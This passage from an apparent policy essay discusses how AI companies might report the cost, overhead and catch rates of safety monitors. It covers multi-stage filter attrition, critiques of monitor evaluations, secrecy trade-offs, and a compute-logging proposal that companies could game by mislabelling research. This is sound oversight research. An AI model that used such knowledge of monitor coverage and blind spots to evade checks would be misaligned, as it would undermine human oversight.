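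| How well does it work at this setting? | It catches 80 of 100 harmful test cases and flags 0.1% of harmless requests |
| How much work reaches people? | About 1,080 flags a day at ten minutes each, or 180 hours |
| Who waits, and for how long? | Every user, for 0.3 seconds before the first word |
| What are the fixed costs? | 300 hours to build and test each version |
| What does the count leave out? | Users' time after wrong refusals |

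For a system with several stages, the catch rate should cover the whole chain. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful cases and two later filters each keep 80% of the harmful cases they receive, only about 61% reach a person. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters. It recommends that companies publish the share of attack transcripts that reach human review and the share of outputs they monitor in each kind of use.

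GovAI also criticizes a figure from OpenAI, whose monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a perfect score on those cases is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtler ones. The entry for quality therefore needs a description of the test cases as well as a percentage.

### Secrecy and small teams

Companies have legitimate reasons to leave parts of such a form blank. For example, a reported overhead can reveal the size of a secret model. If a company says an open 4-billion-parameter monitor adds 1% to its computation, and both models process the same text, a competitor can infer that the secret model has about 400 billion active parameters. A range of 0.5% to 2% would reveal less, because it is consistent with anything from 200 to 800 billion, and it is still precise enough for most readers who want to know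 whether monitoring adds too much computation.

The cost ratio reveals very little when the monitor is secret too. Anthropic's 2026 paper, for example, reports relative costs, the share of traffic escalated and the refusal rate without giving the size of any model. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold absolute amounts than to withhold the baseline or the denominator.

Detailed results about quality are more sensitive, because a list of the attacks a monitor misses would help attackers. A company could publish an overall catch rate and show the breakdown to an auditor. The auditor could also check cost ratios based on confidential figures, such as the illustrative costs in Anthropic's study of cheap monitors.

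University groups and small companies may have no production traffic and no reviewers whose hours they could record. But they can estimate FLOPs from parameter and token counts, time the monitor on one machine, and write "not measured" for any other cost so that readers don't assume it is zero.

Quality is the hardest entry to fill in, because telling two similar monitors apart can take thousands of harmful test cases, which few small teams could collect. If conference reviewers demanded that precision from everyone, they would mostly favour large laboratories. It would be more reasonable for them to ask for the evidence each paper's claims need. A paper that introduces a new kind of probe could leave most of the form blank, but one that calls the probe cheaper should at least give the unit, the baseline, and the error rates with the number of test cases.

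### Logging computation by purpose

A company can fill in the form only if it knows how much computation its monitors use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would record this as a by-product. The system is meant to let outsiders verify that AI companies are slowing down research that makes models more capable, by checking that they have moved computation from that research to other purposes.

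Each company would keep a database of all its computation in GPU-hours, sorted into research and development, inference for customers, internal inference and monitoring. Each monitoring entry would include its owner, the chip type, the time, the model, the number of tokens and a pointer to the work being monitored. It would also include the transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep one.

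The pointer is the most useful part for measuring overhead because it links each monitor to the work it checked. Anyone with access to the database could add up the GPU-hours for a set of monitors and divide by the GPU-hours for the work they checked. They could also see how much work had no monitor.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, separate research that improves capabilities from everything else, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. It might publish the resulting shares every two weeks and explain its methods and possible errors. An outside auditor would verify the shares. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. They would later move the disclosures to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

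In their invented example of a disclosure, safeguard classifiers take 4% of a company's computation and serving customers takes 21%, including 2% that also feeds back into training. If the classifiers monitor only customers' traffic, they add 4 ÷ 21, or about 19%, to the computation used to serve customers. A company making a real disclosure would also have to decide which percentage to quote.

The proposal is an incomplete measure of oversight because it leaves out reviewers' hours and the number of harmful cases the monitors catch. A probe that runs inside the protected model's forward pass might also not appear as a separate entry, though it usually takes very little computation.

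Companies might also mislabel work. If monitoring counts as harmless and capabilities research doesn't, a company under pressure to slow down would gain by reporting some of its research as monitoring. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and they list misclassified research and unreported outside computation among the attacks that worry them most. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computation, the error could exceed the 4% that the example company uses for safeguard classifiers. The disclosures could then show whether a company had moved much of its computation away from capabilities research, but only roughly how much it used for monitoring.

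Keeping such a database would burden a small company, and an appendix to the proposal discusses how to limit the scheme to frontier companies. These companies run the largest monitoring systems and presumably already track much of their computation, so they could comply most easily.
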